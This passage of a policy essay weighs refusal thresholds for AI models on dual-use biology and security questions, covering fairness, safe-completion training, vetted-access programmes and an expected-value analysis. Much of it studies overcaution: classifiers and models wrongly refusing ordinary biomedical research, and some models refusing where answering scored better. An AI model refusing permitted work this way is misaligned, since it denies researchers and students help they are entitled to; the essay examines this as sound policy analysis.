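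The fact that people switch is not enough to support that conclusion. If everyone could switch easily, refusals would stop nobody, but they would also do very little harm to honest users. The Lassa researcher lost some time and still got a design. For refusals to do serious harm while stopping few attackers, honest people must find it harder to switch than attackers do. Sometimes they will, because a hospital, for example, may let its staff use only one approved AI system, a rule that would not restrict a criminal. But an unskilled attacker may not know which alternatives give reliable answers.

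Supporters of a standing preference for refusal can also argue that a delay of a few months is worthwhile. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that holding back a new capability can give defenders time to prepare, although they think the urgent task is then to use that time. When nobody can take back information once it is released, a six-month delay is a real gain if governments use it to improve their defences. And if every developer answers a dangerous question because some other developer will, the most permissive developer sets the policy for all of them.

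Refusals can weaken defences against cyberattacks. In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor warn that if developers make models useless for finding flaws in important software, the people who protect it will lose a valuable tool while motivated attackers train their own. In their 2026 essay, they note that automated programs have long been far better than unaided humans at finding such flaws, and became core tools of defence even though attackers could download them too.

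This record is less reassuring for biology. A software company can often release a fix within days of learning about a flaw, but nobody can vaccinate a population that quickly against a new virus. Defenders of caution can therefore accept the argument when it is applied to hacking and still reject it for pathogens.

### Fairness and blame

Critics also think it is unfair to restrict many innocent people because of a few wrongdoers. Kapoor and Narayanan make this objection to government restrictions on AI companies, which can deny the public useful tools. They cite a bill that Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced after the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing. The first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information online. The law that eventually passed applied only to people who knowingly aided a crime, but an AI provider can rarely verify intentions, so it restricts the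 information itself.

A 2025 essay appeals to the liberal democratic principle that the state should not limit people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. An AI company has more latitude than a state, since its customers can leave. But anyone who defends a preference for refusal on that ground has to admit that attackers can leave too.

The burden may also be uneven. The Lassa researcher worries that it will fall heavily on scientists who study diseases endemic to poorer countries. In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a post on OpenAI's forum, an academic user who fully accepts the need for safeguards around dangerous work describes repeated obstacles to ordinary biomedical research.

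Defenders can answer that societies often burden many people because of a few. Airport staff search every passenger, and most people put up with it because the search is short and makes their own flight safer. A refusal that delays a student by five minutes is similar. Refusing the same scientist every working day is harder to excuse, and it is more unfair if the provider could have avoided it with a more accurate classifier.

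Some critics suspect that AI companies refuse too much because the public blames them for visible harms and never notices the losses that refusals cause. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* describes the same problem in drug regulation. If a drug kills a child, reporters interview the grieving parents and the public condemns the officials who approved it, but parents whose child dies because a drug wasn't approved may never learn that the drug existed.

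Henry Miller led the FDA team that reviewed genetically engineered insulin in the early 1980s. He recalled that the team was ready to recommend approval after four months, when the average review took more than two and a half years. His supervisor agreed that the evidence was compelling but refused to sign, saying "think how bad it will look that we approved the drug so quickly". In *The Invisible Graveyard*, Pandolfi quotes Alexander Schmidt, a former FDA commissioner, who could not find a single case of a congressional committee investigating a failure to approve a drug.

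Viscusi and Zeckhauser describe an experiment that suggests fear of blame can lead people to choose the more dangerous option. In it, 91 state judges imagined running a drug company and chose which of two drugs to sell. The old drug had a well-established 1 in 100,000 risk of killing a patient. The best estimate for the new drug was 1 in 150,000, but some scientists thought the risk could be as high as 1 in 50,000. Although the new drug was probably safer, 57 percent of the judges chose the old one, mainly because they feared greater legal liability.

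An AI company has similar reasons for caution. If an attacker used its model, investigators might find the conversation, whereas nobody is likely to trace a late vaccine to a refused question. But the company has competitors, which the FDA does not, and its customers notice refusals immediately. The Next Web reports that Fable's over-blocking became a running joke, and Anthropic loosened the safeguards within about two months. A company would also bear only a small part of the damage from an epidemic, which is a reason to expect it to be less cautious than it should be. Fear of blame is a good reason to examine a company's refusal threshold closely, but it does not show that the threshold is too strict.

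### How much caution the critics would keep

The anonymous biologist published by Cremieux rejects the precautionary starting point. The biologist argues that all technology is dual-use, so anyone who wants to restrict a product must first show that its balance of harm and benefit is unusually bad, and a vivid story about a catastrophe does not count as evidence. The biologist makes an exception for nuclear weapons, because people built them to kill. A sudden leap in a model's abilities would also worry the biologist, who believes, however, that abilities grow gradually enough for society to respond as dangers appear.

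That approach works well for products such as cars, whose accidents are limited in size and help engineers learn what to fix, but much less well if the first clear evidence of danger could be an epidemic. The biologist has a stronger case in complaining that outsiders cannot inspect the tests Anthropic uses to justify its safeguards. Publishing every test question might reveal hazards, but a company that asks millions of people to accept wrongful refusals owes them some independent check on its reasons.

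Other critics accept asymmetric caution within limits. Narayanan and Kapoor want models to refuse to produce material that is harmful in itself, such as sexual images of children, and agree that trained refusals can hinder casual wrongdoers. The Lassa researcher says AI models should have biological safeguards.

*The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (2025) offers a way to express this limited position. It compares the expected loss from wrongly blocking a technology with the expected loss from wrongly allowing it. Under its rule, a regulator should block the technology if the loss from wrongly blocking it is small enough relative to the loss from wrongly allowing it, and allow it if that ratio is large enough. For ratios between those two thresholds, the paper recommends waiting and monitoring, for instance through trials of limited size and duration. Moderate critics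 and defenders could both accept this rule while disagreeing about the size of the losses.

SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* (2026) shows what such limits might look like for individual requests. Its test includes one group of prompts that models should refuse for everyone, and 149 dual-use prompts that they should refuse for the general public but answer for verified researchers. Another 144 prompts are harmless but close to risky subjects, and a model that refused every biology question would fail all of them because the test expects models to always answer them.

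## The case for varying the answer and the access

A third position is that both sides are wrong to argue over where to put one threshold between a full answer and a refusal, because a provider can instead vary how much detail an answer contains or who may receive it. The largest AI companies now do both. This position starts from cases like SecureBio's dual-use prompts, where the right response depends on who is asking.

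### Judging the answer instead of the asker

Until GPT-5, OpenAI trained its models to answer safe requests in full and refuse unsafe ones. OpenAI's August 2025 paper on safe completions shows how badly this can work. The researchers sent o3, a model trained this way, two requests for the same technical details about igniting a firework composition. o3 supplied everything when the wording resembled an engineering problem but refused when it sounded slightly more like a plan. The refusal protected very little, since anyone refused could reword the request and try again.

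The newer method trains the model to consider what its answer would make possible. In the first stage, the developers attach the written policy for a subject to each sample request and have a model reason about the policy before it answers. Another model discards examples whose answers break the policy. The developers then remove the policy text and train on the request, the reasoning and the answer, so that the model learns to apply the policy without seeing it.

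These examples teach the model to respond in three ways. It answers a harmless request in full. If the policy restricts some of the content, the model gives a safe completion in the strict sense, which is general guidance without the operational detail. If it cannot safely give even partial help, it declines, briefly explains why and suggests an alternative.

The second stage uses reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers, receives a score for each and becomes more likely to produce the kind that scores well. One scoring model gives each answer a safety score *s*. A fully compliant answer gets 1, a severe or definite violation gets 0, and a minor or borderline violation falls in between. Another gives a helpfulness score *h*, also from 0 to 1. An answer can earn a high *h* by doing what the user asked, or by serving the user's goals indirectly with a clear explanation and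 a useful alternative. The reward *r* is the product of the two scores:

*r* = *h* × *s*

In this example with invented scores, a user asks a dual-use biology question. A complete protocol might get an *h* of 1 and an *s* of 0, for a reward of 0. A bare "I can't help with that" has an *s* of 1 but an *h* of only 0.1, for a reward of 0.1. A general explanation that omits the hazardous steps has an *h* of 0.6 and an *s* of 1, for a reward of 0.6, so the model learns to prefer it.

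Multiplying the scores also means that a mild violation can earn more than a careful answer if it is helpful enough. For example, if an answer with slightly too much detail gets an *h* of 0.9 and an *s* of 0.7, its reward is 0.63, a little more than the careful answer earned. A severe violation can never do this, however helpful it is, so the formula applies extreme caution to the worst answers and something closer to an ordinary trade-off to borderline ones. That seems sensible, though it depends heavily on how strictly the safety model scores answers.

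OpenAI also rewrote its policy on illicit behaviour, which used to depend on whether the user seemed to want advice on wrongdoing. The policy now depends on whether the answer would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act, for instance through step-by-step guidance or troubleshooting. A model may now give a broad overview of how car thieves work. But if a user states a harmful intent, such as wanting to blow up a building, the model should refuse even general information that the policy would otherwise allow.

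### What the comparisons found

OpenAI tested the method on two versions of a small reasoning model that differed only in their safety training. It also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which was trained to give safe completions. That comparison is more realistic, but it is weaker evidence about the method itself because the two models differ in many other ways. The researchers took about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT use and generated four answers to each. Another model graded the answers for safety and rated the safe ones for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 4.

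In the controlled comparison, safe-completion training made answers to dual-use requests safer and left safety about the same on harmless and malicious ones. Safety fell slightly on malicious requests about illicit acts, but OpenAI thinks the decline came mostly from less serious mistakes. Helpfulness rose a little on harmless and dual-use requests and by more than one point on malicious ones. GPT-5 was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use requests and by 10 on malicious ones.

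The large gain in helpfulness scores on malicious requests doesn't necessarily mean that users got more of what they asked for, because the scale gives a bare refusal 1 point and an answer that offers only safety education 2 points. The smaller gain on dual-use requests is better evidence that legitimate users benefit.

For biology, OpenAI used 620 prompts, some that could have drawn out dangerous detail and others that only looked risky. In the controlled comparison, the safe-completion model matched the refusal-trained one on safety and scored about half a point higher on helpfulness. Of the biology answers marked unsafe, the grader rated 14.7 percent of GPT-5's as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7 percent of o3's. This result bears most directly on irreversible disclosure, because an answer that nobody can take back does less damage if it contains less that a wrongdoer can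 use.

People who had not seen OpenAI's policy then compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They could call a pair of answers equally helpful, so the preferences do not add up to 100 percent.

| Model | Answers rated safe | Preferred as more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal-trained test model | 87% | 30% |
| Safe-completion test model | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

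The share of answers that reviewers called clearly unsafe fell by a third in the controlled comparison and by half between o3 and GPT-5. Reviewers still rated about one in ten answers from the better models as unsafe or borderline unsafe.

Safe completions help some legitimate users much more than others. When GPT-5 received the firework request that o3 had answered in full, it withheld the figures, pointed to the relevant safety standards and offered to draft a list of questions for suppliers. That response would probably satisfy a curious reader, but for a pyrotechnician who needed the figures it amounts to a refusal. Likewise, a student who asks how vaccines work loses nothing under this method, but a virologist who asks about the withheld step gets little.

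OpenAI's paper notes that Anthropic had already reported a similar approach for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, with a preference for responses that both followed policy and helped more. But later models have not relied on this method alone. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), a safety report on a specialised biology model, the company's general-purpose GPT-5.5 was still trained to refuse some sophisticated biology questions, and OpenAI ran automated monitors on its flagship models that could block an unsafe answer in real time. GPT-6 Astra, released later in 2026, also combines trained refusals with classifiers. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the company's standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers", and OpenAI's remedy for those researchers is to vary their access.

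### A biology model with fewer refusals

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (April 2026) announced a model for biology and drug discovery, available only to organisations that the company had approved. Early partners included the drug makers Amgen and Moderna. In June, OpenAI followed it with GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a version of GPT-5.5 trained further on biology data. OpenAI trained this model not to refuse sophisticated biology questions and left off the monitors that block answers in real time. It describes customer vetting as the primary safeguard.

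Approved customers gain more from the lack of refusals than from any extra knowledge. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 scored 63 percent on a test based on real laboratory work, compared with 56 percent for the general model, GPT-5.5. It scored 53 percent on finding errors in unpublished laboratory procedures, compared with 44 percent for GPT-5.5. On a virology troubleshooting test, it scored 51 percent, slightly below GPT-5.5's 54 percent. OpenAI had not specifically trained it on virology or on creating biological threats.

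To qualify, an organisation has to show that it does legitimate research with a public benefit, has good safety oversight, and can restrict the model to authorised staff on secure systems. OpenAI checks that a business is what it claims to be and screens it for compliance problems. Some government bodies can apply by a separate route for work such as biodefence and public health. Every customer must guard against misuse by its own employees.

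The model still refuses malicious requests for meaningful help making a biological weapon, and it keeps GPT-5.5's limits on hacking. After granting access, OpenAI uses classifiers and sometimes specialist reviewers to watch for suspicious use, and it can narrow or revoke access.

Organisations that want fewer obstacles on OpenAI's ordinary models can use a different scheme. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* lists approved uses, from vaccine development to regulatory paperwork. Applicants must prove who they are and which organisation they belong to. On the form, they attest that they have channels for reporting misconduct, controls on insiders and a named person who monitors insider threats. They also agree to tell OpenAI within 24 hours if they suspect misuse, and to cover its costs if a breach of the terms leads to third-party claims.

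### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, published in September 2026, describes a single model released under two names with different safeguards. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.1, but the system passes questions about life sciences research and development to a less capable Opus model. Claude Mythos 5.1 has more permissive safeguards and is open only to users Anthropic has vetted.

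Biologists get Mythos through the Life Sciences Verification Program. It gives life-science professionals safeguards designed for research and development, and leaves all other safeguards in place. Anthropic developed the program with the US government, and the first participants were all US organisations. By November, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* was inviting life-science researchers to apply for the next version. Anthropic keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days by default to monitor for misuse.

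The restricted abilities are valuable. Anthropic had Mythos 5.1 design proteins that attach to chosen targets, an early step in developing many medicines, and sent the designs to outside laboratories. Across 12 targets, nearly half of the designs worked, compared with the 10 to 15 percent typical in the field. A biologist who cannot pass the vetting cannot get help of that quality.

Anthropic's two versions share a model, so Anthropic can tighten or loosen the version for vetted users by changing the classifiers. OpenAI trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5 itself to be permissive. If OpenAI regretted this, it could cut customers off at once, but it would have to retrain the model or add a classifier to make the answers more cautious.

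### How good the vetting has to be

The earlier invented example illustrates what vetting could achieve. The provider received 20 harmful requests a month. Under its strict threshold, it answered 1 of them and wrongly refused 300,000 other requests, while under its looser threshold it answered 2 and wrongly refused 100,000.

Suppose professional biologists sent 200,000 of the 300,000 wrongly refused questions, which is plausible because their work most resembles hazardous work. If the provider keeps the strict threshold for the public but vets the biologists and answers everything they ask, wrongful refusals fall to 100,000, the same as under the looser threshold.

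Suppose *v* of the 20 harmful requests come from accounts the provider has approved. It answers all of those, plus 5 percent of the remaining 20 − *v*, which makes 1 + 0.95*v* harmful answers a month. That is fewer than 2 as long as *v* is below about 1.05. If more than about one of the 20 harmful requests came from an approved account, the provider would do better to loosen the rules for everybody, which would also avoid the work of approving accounts.

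The calculation makes vetting look worse than it is in one respect, since the real schemes still refuse openly malicious requests from approved users. But it is too favorable in another, because a harmful request from an approved account may well come from someone with a laboratory and years of training, who is much more able to act on the answer than a member of the public.

### What a vetted user can still do

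OpenAI cannot take back an answer, even from a vetted user. An approved scientist can copy it, take it to the next job or have it stolen. If a customer reports a stolen password within 24 hours, OpenAI can shut the account, but the thief keeps what he has already read. This weakness is greatest in GPT-Rosalind-5.5, where no monitor blocks answers in real time. If the model fails to refuse, the only protection before disclosure is OpenAI's decision to approve the organisation, perhaps made months earlier.

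Vetting does make answers traceable to the institution that received them, and an institution that has promised to cover OpenAI's costs has a financial reason to supervise its staff. Traceability and supervision could deter someone with a career to lose, but they would do much less to deter someone who no longer cared about consequences. If an epidemic did occur, no payment between the two companies would help its victims.

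Credentials are also poor evidence of intentions. They show that a person has training and a job, but someone with both may still want to do harm. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) reports that Anthropic has blocked scientists over work that could support biological weapons. OpenAI plainly expects the problem, since it asks customers for controls on insiders. Its checks mostly concern the organisation, which then decides which employees get an account. A drug company with a security department can probably make that decision well, but a six-person laboratory whose director also monitors insider threats may not.

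Still, vetting can remove most of the risk posed by the general public, even if it reveals little about any one scientist. Hardly any of the many unsophisticated wrongdoers Lewis and colleagues described could pass as a pharmaceutical company with a biosafety committee. Vetting keeps detailed help from them but accepts more risk from the few who could pass. That tradeoff is good unless the model gives those few a capability they would otherwise lack.

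### People without an institution

Requiring an organisational affiliation excludes both amateurs and honest people who work alone. OpenAI's trusted access for biology has this requirement, and it covers scientific education only under an institution's supervision. An independent consultant or a student working on a project at home therefore cannot qualify alone. The earlier Special Access Program is narrower still, because it is for select institutions that already have service agreements with OpenAI. These institutions request an application through their account representative.

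Institutional rank affects access even when nothing hazardous is on offer. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* announced 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions in August 2026. The subscriptions do not loosen the biology safeguards, yet applicants must be principal investigators, heads of research groups, or the equivalent at an academic or nonprofit institution.

Location has been another barrier. GPT-Rosalind was open only to US customers at launch, so a vaccine group in Lagos could not qualify however good its biosafety was. OpenAI opened the scheme to eligible organisations worldwide on 11 September. A laboratory in a poorer country can now apply, but it has to show the same governance and security as Moderna and may struggle to pay for them. An organisation with lawyers and insurance can also sign the agreement to cover OpenAI's costs more easily.

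Checking identities can make a restriction narrower. In June 2026 the US government blocked foreign users from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* explains that Anthropic had no immediate way to tell who was foreign, so it withdrew both models altogether. A working identity check could have let American users keep them, but it would also have made it simple to exclude everyone else. Identity checks also put privacy at risk, because the company doing them may end up storing scans of government documents and measurements of users' faces.

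Some of this exclusion is a choice. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which loosens the safeguards on hacking, accepts people with ordinary paid subscriptions and has three levels of access. Anthropic could design something similar for biology, with a modest first level for individuals who can show a degree and a plausible project. The case for stricter rules in biology rests on how bad the worst outcome could be, and it is weaker for the lower levels.

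A provider can also vet the project. According to Anthropic's *Rare disease research grants*, projects likely to trigger the biology classifiers may be eligible for exemptions. The announcement gives the example of a small nonprofit already using Claude for such research. Reviewing proposals individually is slow and requires expert staff, so this approach probably works better for dozens of grants than for all biology students.

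### The default for everyone else

Most users will never apply for verified access, so someone must still decide what the model gives them. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the model's safeguards still barred dual-use work such as virology and toxicology after the August update. For unverified users in those fields, the dispute over where to set the refusal threshold is unchanged.

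Commercial timing helped set that default. Anthropic says it began with a very broad classifier because the alternative was to hold Fable 5 back for weeks or months while it refined the safeguards. It later rewrote the rules with advice from experts inside and outside the company. Outsiders had no formal say in either decision, though both may have been right. In *Anthropic report*, the physician Céline Gounder (2026) makes a related complaint about Anthropic's action against suspicious users, pointing out that the company acted voluntarily and that no legal guardrails exist against such use.

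A strict default can have a small effect on average but a much larger one on particular users. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks, Anthropic reports a score of 74.6 percent for Fable 5.2 and 75.3 percent for Mythos 5.2, the same model with looser safeguards. That 0.7-point difference is averaged over many tasks, so it is a poor measure of the effect on a toxicologist whose questions account for the gap.

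Verified access for professionals also reduces the damage a strict default does, so a provider that offers it can reasonably set a stricter one. This holds only if professionals can get access. In August 2026 Anthropic had enrolled only the first participants in its access scheme, so most biologists were already subject to the strict default but did not yet have verified access.

The third position therefore settles part of the dispute. People who need only a general explanation can have one, and scientists at well-run institutions can often have the detail too. For people who need the detail but lack such an institution, the dispute becomes one about vetting, where an official can reject an honest applicant or approve a dishonest one. Either mistake is larger than a mistake about a single request because it affects every question the applicant later asks. The original asymmetry also remains,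 because a rejected laboratory can apply again, but revoking an approved laboratory's access doesn't take back the answers it has already received.

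## Where an expected-value calculation puts the threshold

For users without verified access, someone still has to choose *k*, the number of extra wrongful refusals to accept to prevent one more harmful answer. One way to choose it is to calculate the expected value of each option, by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results, and then pick the option with the highest total.

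### The basic rule

Suppose many people send an AI system the same biology question. Whether it should answer depends on four quantities.

- π is the base rate, the share of those people who intend harm.
- *q* is the uplift, the amount by which an answer raises the chance that a wrongdoer succeeds.
- *H* is the size of the harm if he does.
- *B* is the benefit that a legitimate user loses if the system refuses.

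The chance that any one asker is legitimate is 1 − π, so the expected benefit of an answer is (1 − π)*B*. The chance that the asker is a wrongdoer who succeeds because of the answer is π*q*, so the expected harm is π*qH*. A refusal brings neither. The system should therefore answer when

(1 − π)*B* > π*qH*

If every textbook already contains the answer, *q* is close to zero and the system should answer even when *H* is enormous.

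The rule is a special case of the one in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001), which applies to any classifier whose two kinds of error cause different losses. A bank, for example, can rationally decline a large card payment that is probably legitimate, because it loses far more by paying for a fraud than by annoying a customer. Similarly, an AI system should refuse once the probability that the asker means harm exceeds *B*/(*B* + *qH*), which may be far below one half. Answering someone who means harm causes a loss of *qH* on average, and a wrongful refusal causes a loss of *B*, so *k* equals *qH*/*B*.

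Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different starting points. A well-known loan dataset assigns a cost of 1 to turning away a good customer, 5 to lending to a bad one, and 0 to a correct decision. These costs are incoherent because a bank that turns someone away has the same money afterwards whether or not that person would have repaid, yet the dataset gives the two cases different costs. The equivalent mistake in refusal policy is to count *B* once as a gain from answering and again as a loss from refusing, which doubles the apparent benefit of answering.

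If the alternative to a full answer is a fallback or a safe completion, *B* and *q* both shrink, because they count only what the full answer adds to the partial one. *B* becomes the extra value to an honest user, and *q* becomes the extra help to a wrongdoer.

### Adding a warning signal

Requests are seldom worded identically, and the differences are evidence of whether a request is harmful or legitimate. The likelihood ratio *L* measures how many times more common a signal is among harmful requests than among legitimate ones. If an odd combination of topics appears in 40 percent of harmful requests and 2 percent of legitimate ones, its *L* is 20. A signal with an *L* below 1 is evidence that the request is legitimate.

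By Bayes' theorem, the odds that an asker means harm are π/(1 − π) before the system sees the signal and *L* times that afterwards. Putting the new odds into the basic rule shows that the system should refuse when

*L* > (1 − π)*B*/(π*qH*)

The right-hand side is the refusal threshold, the strength of evidence the system needs before it declines. A threshold of 20 means it should answer unless something looks distinctly wrong. If the threshold is below 1, it should refuse unless something looks reassuring.

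A classifier's confidence can be misleading. Developers may well train a classifier on equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, because harmful ones are rare in real use. Elkan derived a formula for correcting the resulting probabilities to reflect the true base rate, which holds if harmful requests look the same in training as in use, and harmless ones do too. If such a classifier assigns a 95 percent probability that a request is harmful, *L* is 19. With a true base rate of one in a million, the corrected probability is about 1 in 53,000.

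### An invented example

The figures in this example are illustrative, not measured. Let *B* be $20, *H* be $1 trillion and π be one in a million. If each life is valued at $10 million, $1 trillion corresponds to 100,000 deaths.

First suppose that *q* is also one in a million. The expected harm from answering a request is then $1, against an expected benefit of almost exactly $20, so the threshold is *L* = 20. The system should answer the average asker and refuse only when the evidence points fairly strongly towards harm. Even so, a person it refuses at the threshold has only a 1 in 50,000 chance of being a wrongdoer. The classifier's 95 percent confidence falls just short of the threshold, so the system should answer that request.

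If *q* is instead one in ten thousand and everything else stays the same, the expected harm rises to $100 per request and the threshold falls to 0.2. The system should then refuse the average asker and answer only when it sees signs of legitimacy that are at least five times more common among honest users than among wrongdoers.

The provider described earlier could prevent one more harmful answer a month by wrongly refusing 200,000 more requests. In the first case, *k* is 50,000, so the provider should reject the stricter setting. In the second, *k* is 5 million, so it should adopt that setting and probably choose an even stricter one.

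The table gives the threshold for other values of π and *q*, with *B* and *H* unchanged.

| Base rate π | *q* = 1 in 1,000,000 | *q* = 1 in 100,000 | *q* = 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 200 | 20 | 2 |
| 1 in 1 million | 20 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.02 |

### What moves the threshold

The harm is 50 billion times as large as the benefit in all nine cells of the table, yet the system should answer the average asker in six of them. This difference alone therefore does not justify refusing, because a low base rate and a small uplift can offset it.

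Language models do not reliably follow an expected-value threshold, even when they are told the scoring. In *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions and told them the points for a right answer, a wrong answer and a refusal. The test concerned uncertainty about the answer, not hazards, but the arithmetic is the same. With 1 point for a right answer, −8 for a wrong one and 0 for a refusal, a model that is 95 percent confident should answer, since its expected score is 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 8 = 0.55, compared with 0 for refusing. In one sampled response, a model with that confidence reasoned instead that the possible loss outweighed the possible gain. The models, which dated from 2024, also refused some questions when a wrong answer carried no penalty. When refusing was always the best choice, they refused only 6 to 42 percent of a set of hard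 science questions. They chose much better when given a simple gamble with no question to answer.

The threshold depends on the product of π and *q*, the two quantities that anyone setting a policy knows least about. The value of an answer to a student is fairly easy to estimate, and epidemiologists can at least bound the damage from an epidemic. But the added chance of success depends on what a wrongdoer could already find and do, and few wrongdoers identify themselves. Reasonable people could easily disagree about either number by a factor of ten, and changing either one by that much moves the threshold by a factor of ten too.

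A provider unsure which of two estimates of *q* is right should weight each by its probability rather than take the middle of the range. Suppose it thinks that one in a million and one in ten thousand are equally likely. The average is about one in twenty thousand, which makes the expected harm about $50 a request and the threshold 0.4, much closer to the pessimist's threshold than to the optimist's. Even a provider that gave the higher estimate only a 20 percent chance should refuse the average asker. This supports the view of Lewis and colleagues that uncertainty about a hazard should usually make people more careful. It also gives a great deal of influence over the threshold to whoever proposes the most alarming estimate that the provider can't dismiss.

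Irreversibility affects the calculation only by increasing *H*. If people could repair half of the damage, *H* would fall to $500 billion, and the first threshold would rise from 20 to 40. Being unable to repair any of it therefore halves the threshold, which matters much less than the hundredfold difference between the two values of *q*.

### Rules without dollar figures

Some of AI companies' written guidance uses the same factors, although the companies do not publish a dollar value for each refusal. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its models to think and behave, says that the weight given to a possible harm should depend on factors including the probability that an action leads to harm, how much difference Claude's help makes when the information is freely available, and the severity of the harm, "including how reversible or irreversible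 it is". These correspond roughly to π, *q* and *H*. Anthropic also tells Claude never to treat an unhelpful response as automatically safe, which in effect means that *B* is greater than zero.

The document suggests that some tasks may be so dangerous that Claude should decline even if only one user in a million could do harm with them. If *B* is $20, the rule leads to the same conclusion when *qH* exceeds $20 million. For a $1 trillion catastrophe, that means an uplift of more than 1 in 50,000. The document also allows Claude to help with some tasks even if most of the people asking mean ill, because the possible harm is small or the benefit to the others is large.

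However, Anthropic requires Claude to refuse to help create biological weapons, whatever instructions it receives. This departs from the formula, under which a large enough benefit always justifies helping. A fixed rule makes sense if *qH* is so large for the whole category that the calculation would hardly ever favor helping, and if a model that redid the calculation each time could be persuaded to accept the wrong answer.

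Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, come closer to a working version of this calculation. They worked with security practitioners, who wrote and rated a collection of requests, and settled on five properties. The first two, used together to estimate uplift, are how much of an attack the answer would carry out and how much expertise a person would need to do the same thing without the model. The third is harm, taking into account how far it could spread, how likely defenders are to detect it and whether they could reverse it. The last two are the benefit to defenders and how often legitimate users make such requests.

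Reversibility is thus one of several influences on a single rating, as it is on *H*. Linder and colleagues let each organisation set the final threshold according to its tolerance for risk, and they describe their ratings as structured expert judgment rather than objective measurement.

They add up the defensive benefit across all users but assess the harm from a single exchange, on the grounds that a few capable attackers cause most of the damage. That may be good enough for ranking requests, but it would cause trouble in calculating a threshold. To set one, a provider has to measure benefit and harm on the same basis, either per request or per month, for the reason Elkan gave about starting points.

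### Tiny chances of enormous harm

In the first case of the invented example, the $1 of expected harm per request is an average over a trillion requests, one of which does $1 trillion of harm while the rest do none. A provider that answered ten million such requests a month would cause a catastrophe about once every 8,300 years. With the higher *q*, it would cause one about every 83 years.

A clean record therefore does little to show which case is true, even though the two cases call for opposite policies. A provider that answered everybody would have a 99.9 percent chance of going its first ten years without a catastrophe in the first case, and an 89 percent chance in the second.

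The long spans also weaken a common argument for using expected values, which is that over many trials the actual average almost certainly ends up close to the expected one. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, objects that this depends on which gambles people face. In Kosonen's story, Satan offers humanity a coin toss every fifty years. Heads would create an unimaginable number of happy planets, tails would bring fifty years of torture for everyone, and the chance of heads ever coming up is almost zero. Pascal accepts every time because the expected value is positive, and humanity suffers for a billion years. Someone who wanted the policy most likely to turn out best would refuse. A provider that blocks millions of honest requests to avoid a disaster once in 8,300 years is in a similar position, since it will almost certainly block those requests without a disaster ever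 arising for it to prevent.

The difficulty also arises outside expected-value calculations. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years that works with probability 0.999, then for one worth a hundred years with a slightly lower probability, and so on. Each swap looks excellent, but after 50,000 of them the ticket has less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and the person dies that night.

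Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory for ranking such gambles must have one of three unattractive features. Under a reckless theory, it is better to give up any certain good for a tiny enough chance of something vast. Under a timid theory, it is sometimes better to turn down an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a minute increase in risk. Under the remaining theories, A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C. The same choice arises for harms. Someone who is reckless about harms will accept any certain loss to escape a tiny enough chance of a vast enough disaster.

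The expected-value rule is reckless in this sense when applied to refusals with no ceiling on *H*. For any uplift above zero, someone can describe a catastrophe large enough to justify refusing every question in biology. One remedy is to cap *H*. The invented example caps it at $1 trillion, and an epidemic cannot kill more people than are alive. But a cap is hard to defend as a claim about value. Beckstead and Thomas are especially sceptical of a limit on how bad things can get, since an additional year of suffering seems no less bad because many others came before it. *H* also depends on whether we count people who would never be born, which can raise it enormously.

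Another remedy is to ignore any probability below some cut-off. *Summary: Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, an account of a later paper by Kosonen, mentions that Buffon suggested 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a 56-year-old would die on a given day, and that Condorcet suggested 1 in 144,768. Kosonen objects that one can push almost any risk below a cut-off by describing it narrowly, or above it by describing it broadly.

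Whether the risk from a refusal policy is negligible can depend on the period considered, even if the provider answers the same requests in the same way throughout. If a single request has a one in a trillion chance of leading to catastrophe, both Buffon and Condorcet would ignore the risk. Over a month of ten million requests, the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 100,000, which Buffon would ignore but Condorcet would not. Over a year, it is about 1 in 8,300, which neither would ignore.

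Kosonen compares this to an asteroid heading for Earth when people have many cheap defences, each very unlikely to work. Anyone who ignored tiny probabilities would launch none of them, although launching them all would almost certainly save everyone. A commenter on the summary replies that a person chooses only their own actions, so the combined probability of what everyone might do is irrelevant to them. That reply has some force for one AI company among several, since it cannot decide what its competitors will answer. But it doesn't apply to the requests the company receives itself, because one decision about the threshold covers all of them. A company should therefore judge the size of the risk over the life of the policy. Judged that way, the second case's risk of about 1.2 percent a year is not tiny, so taking it seriously doesn't require a theory of Pascal's gambles.

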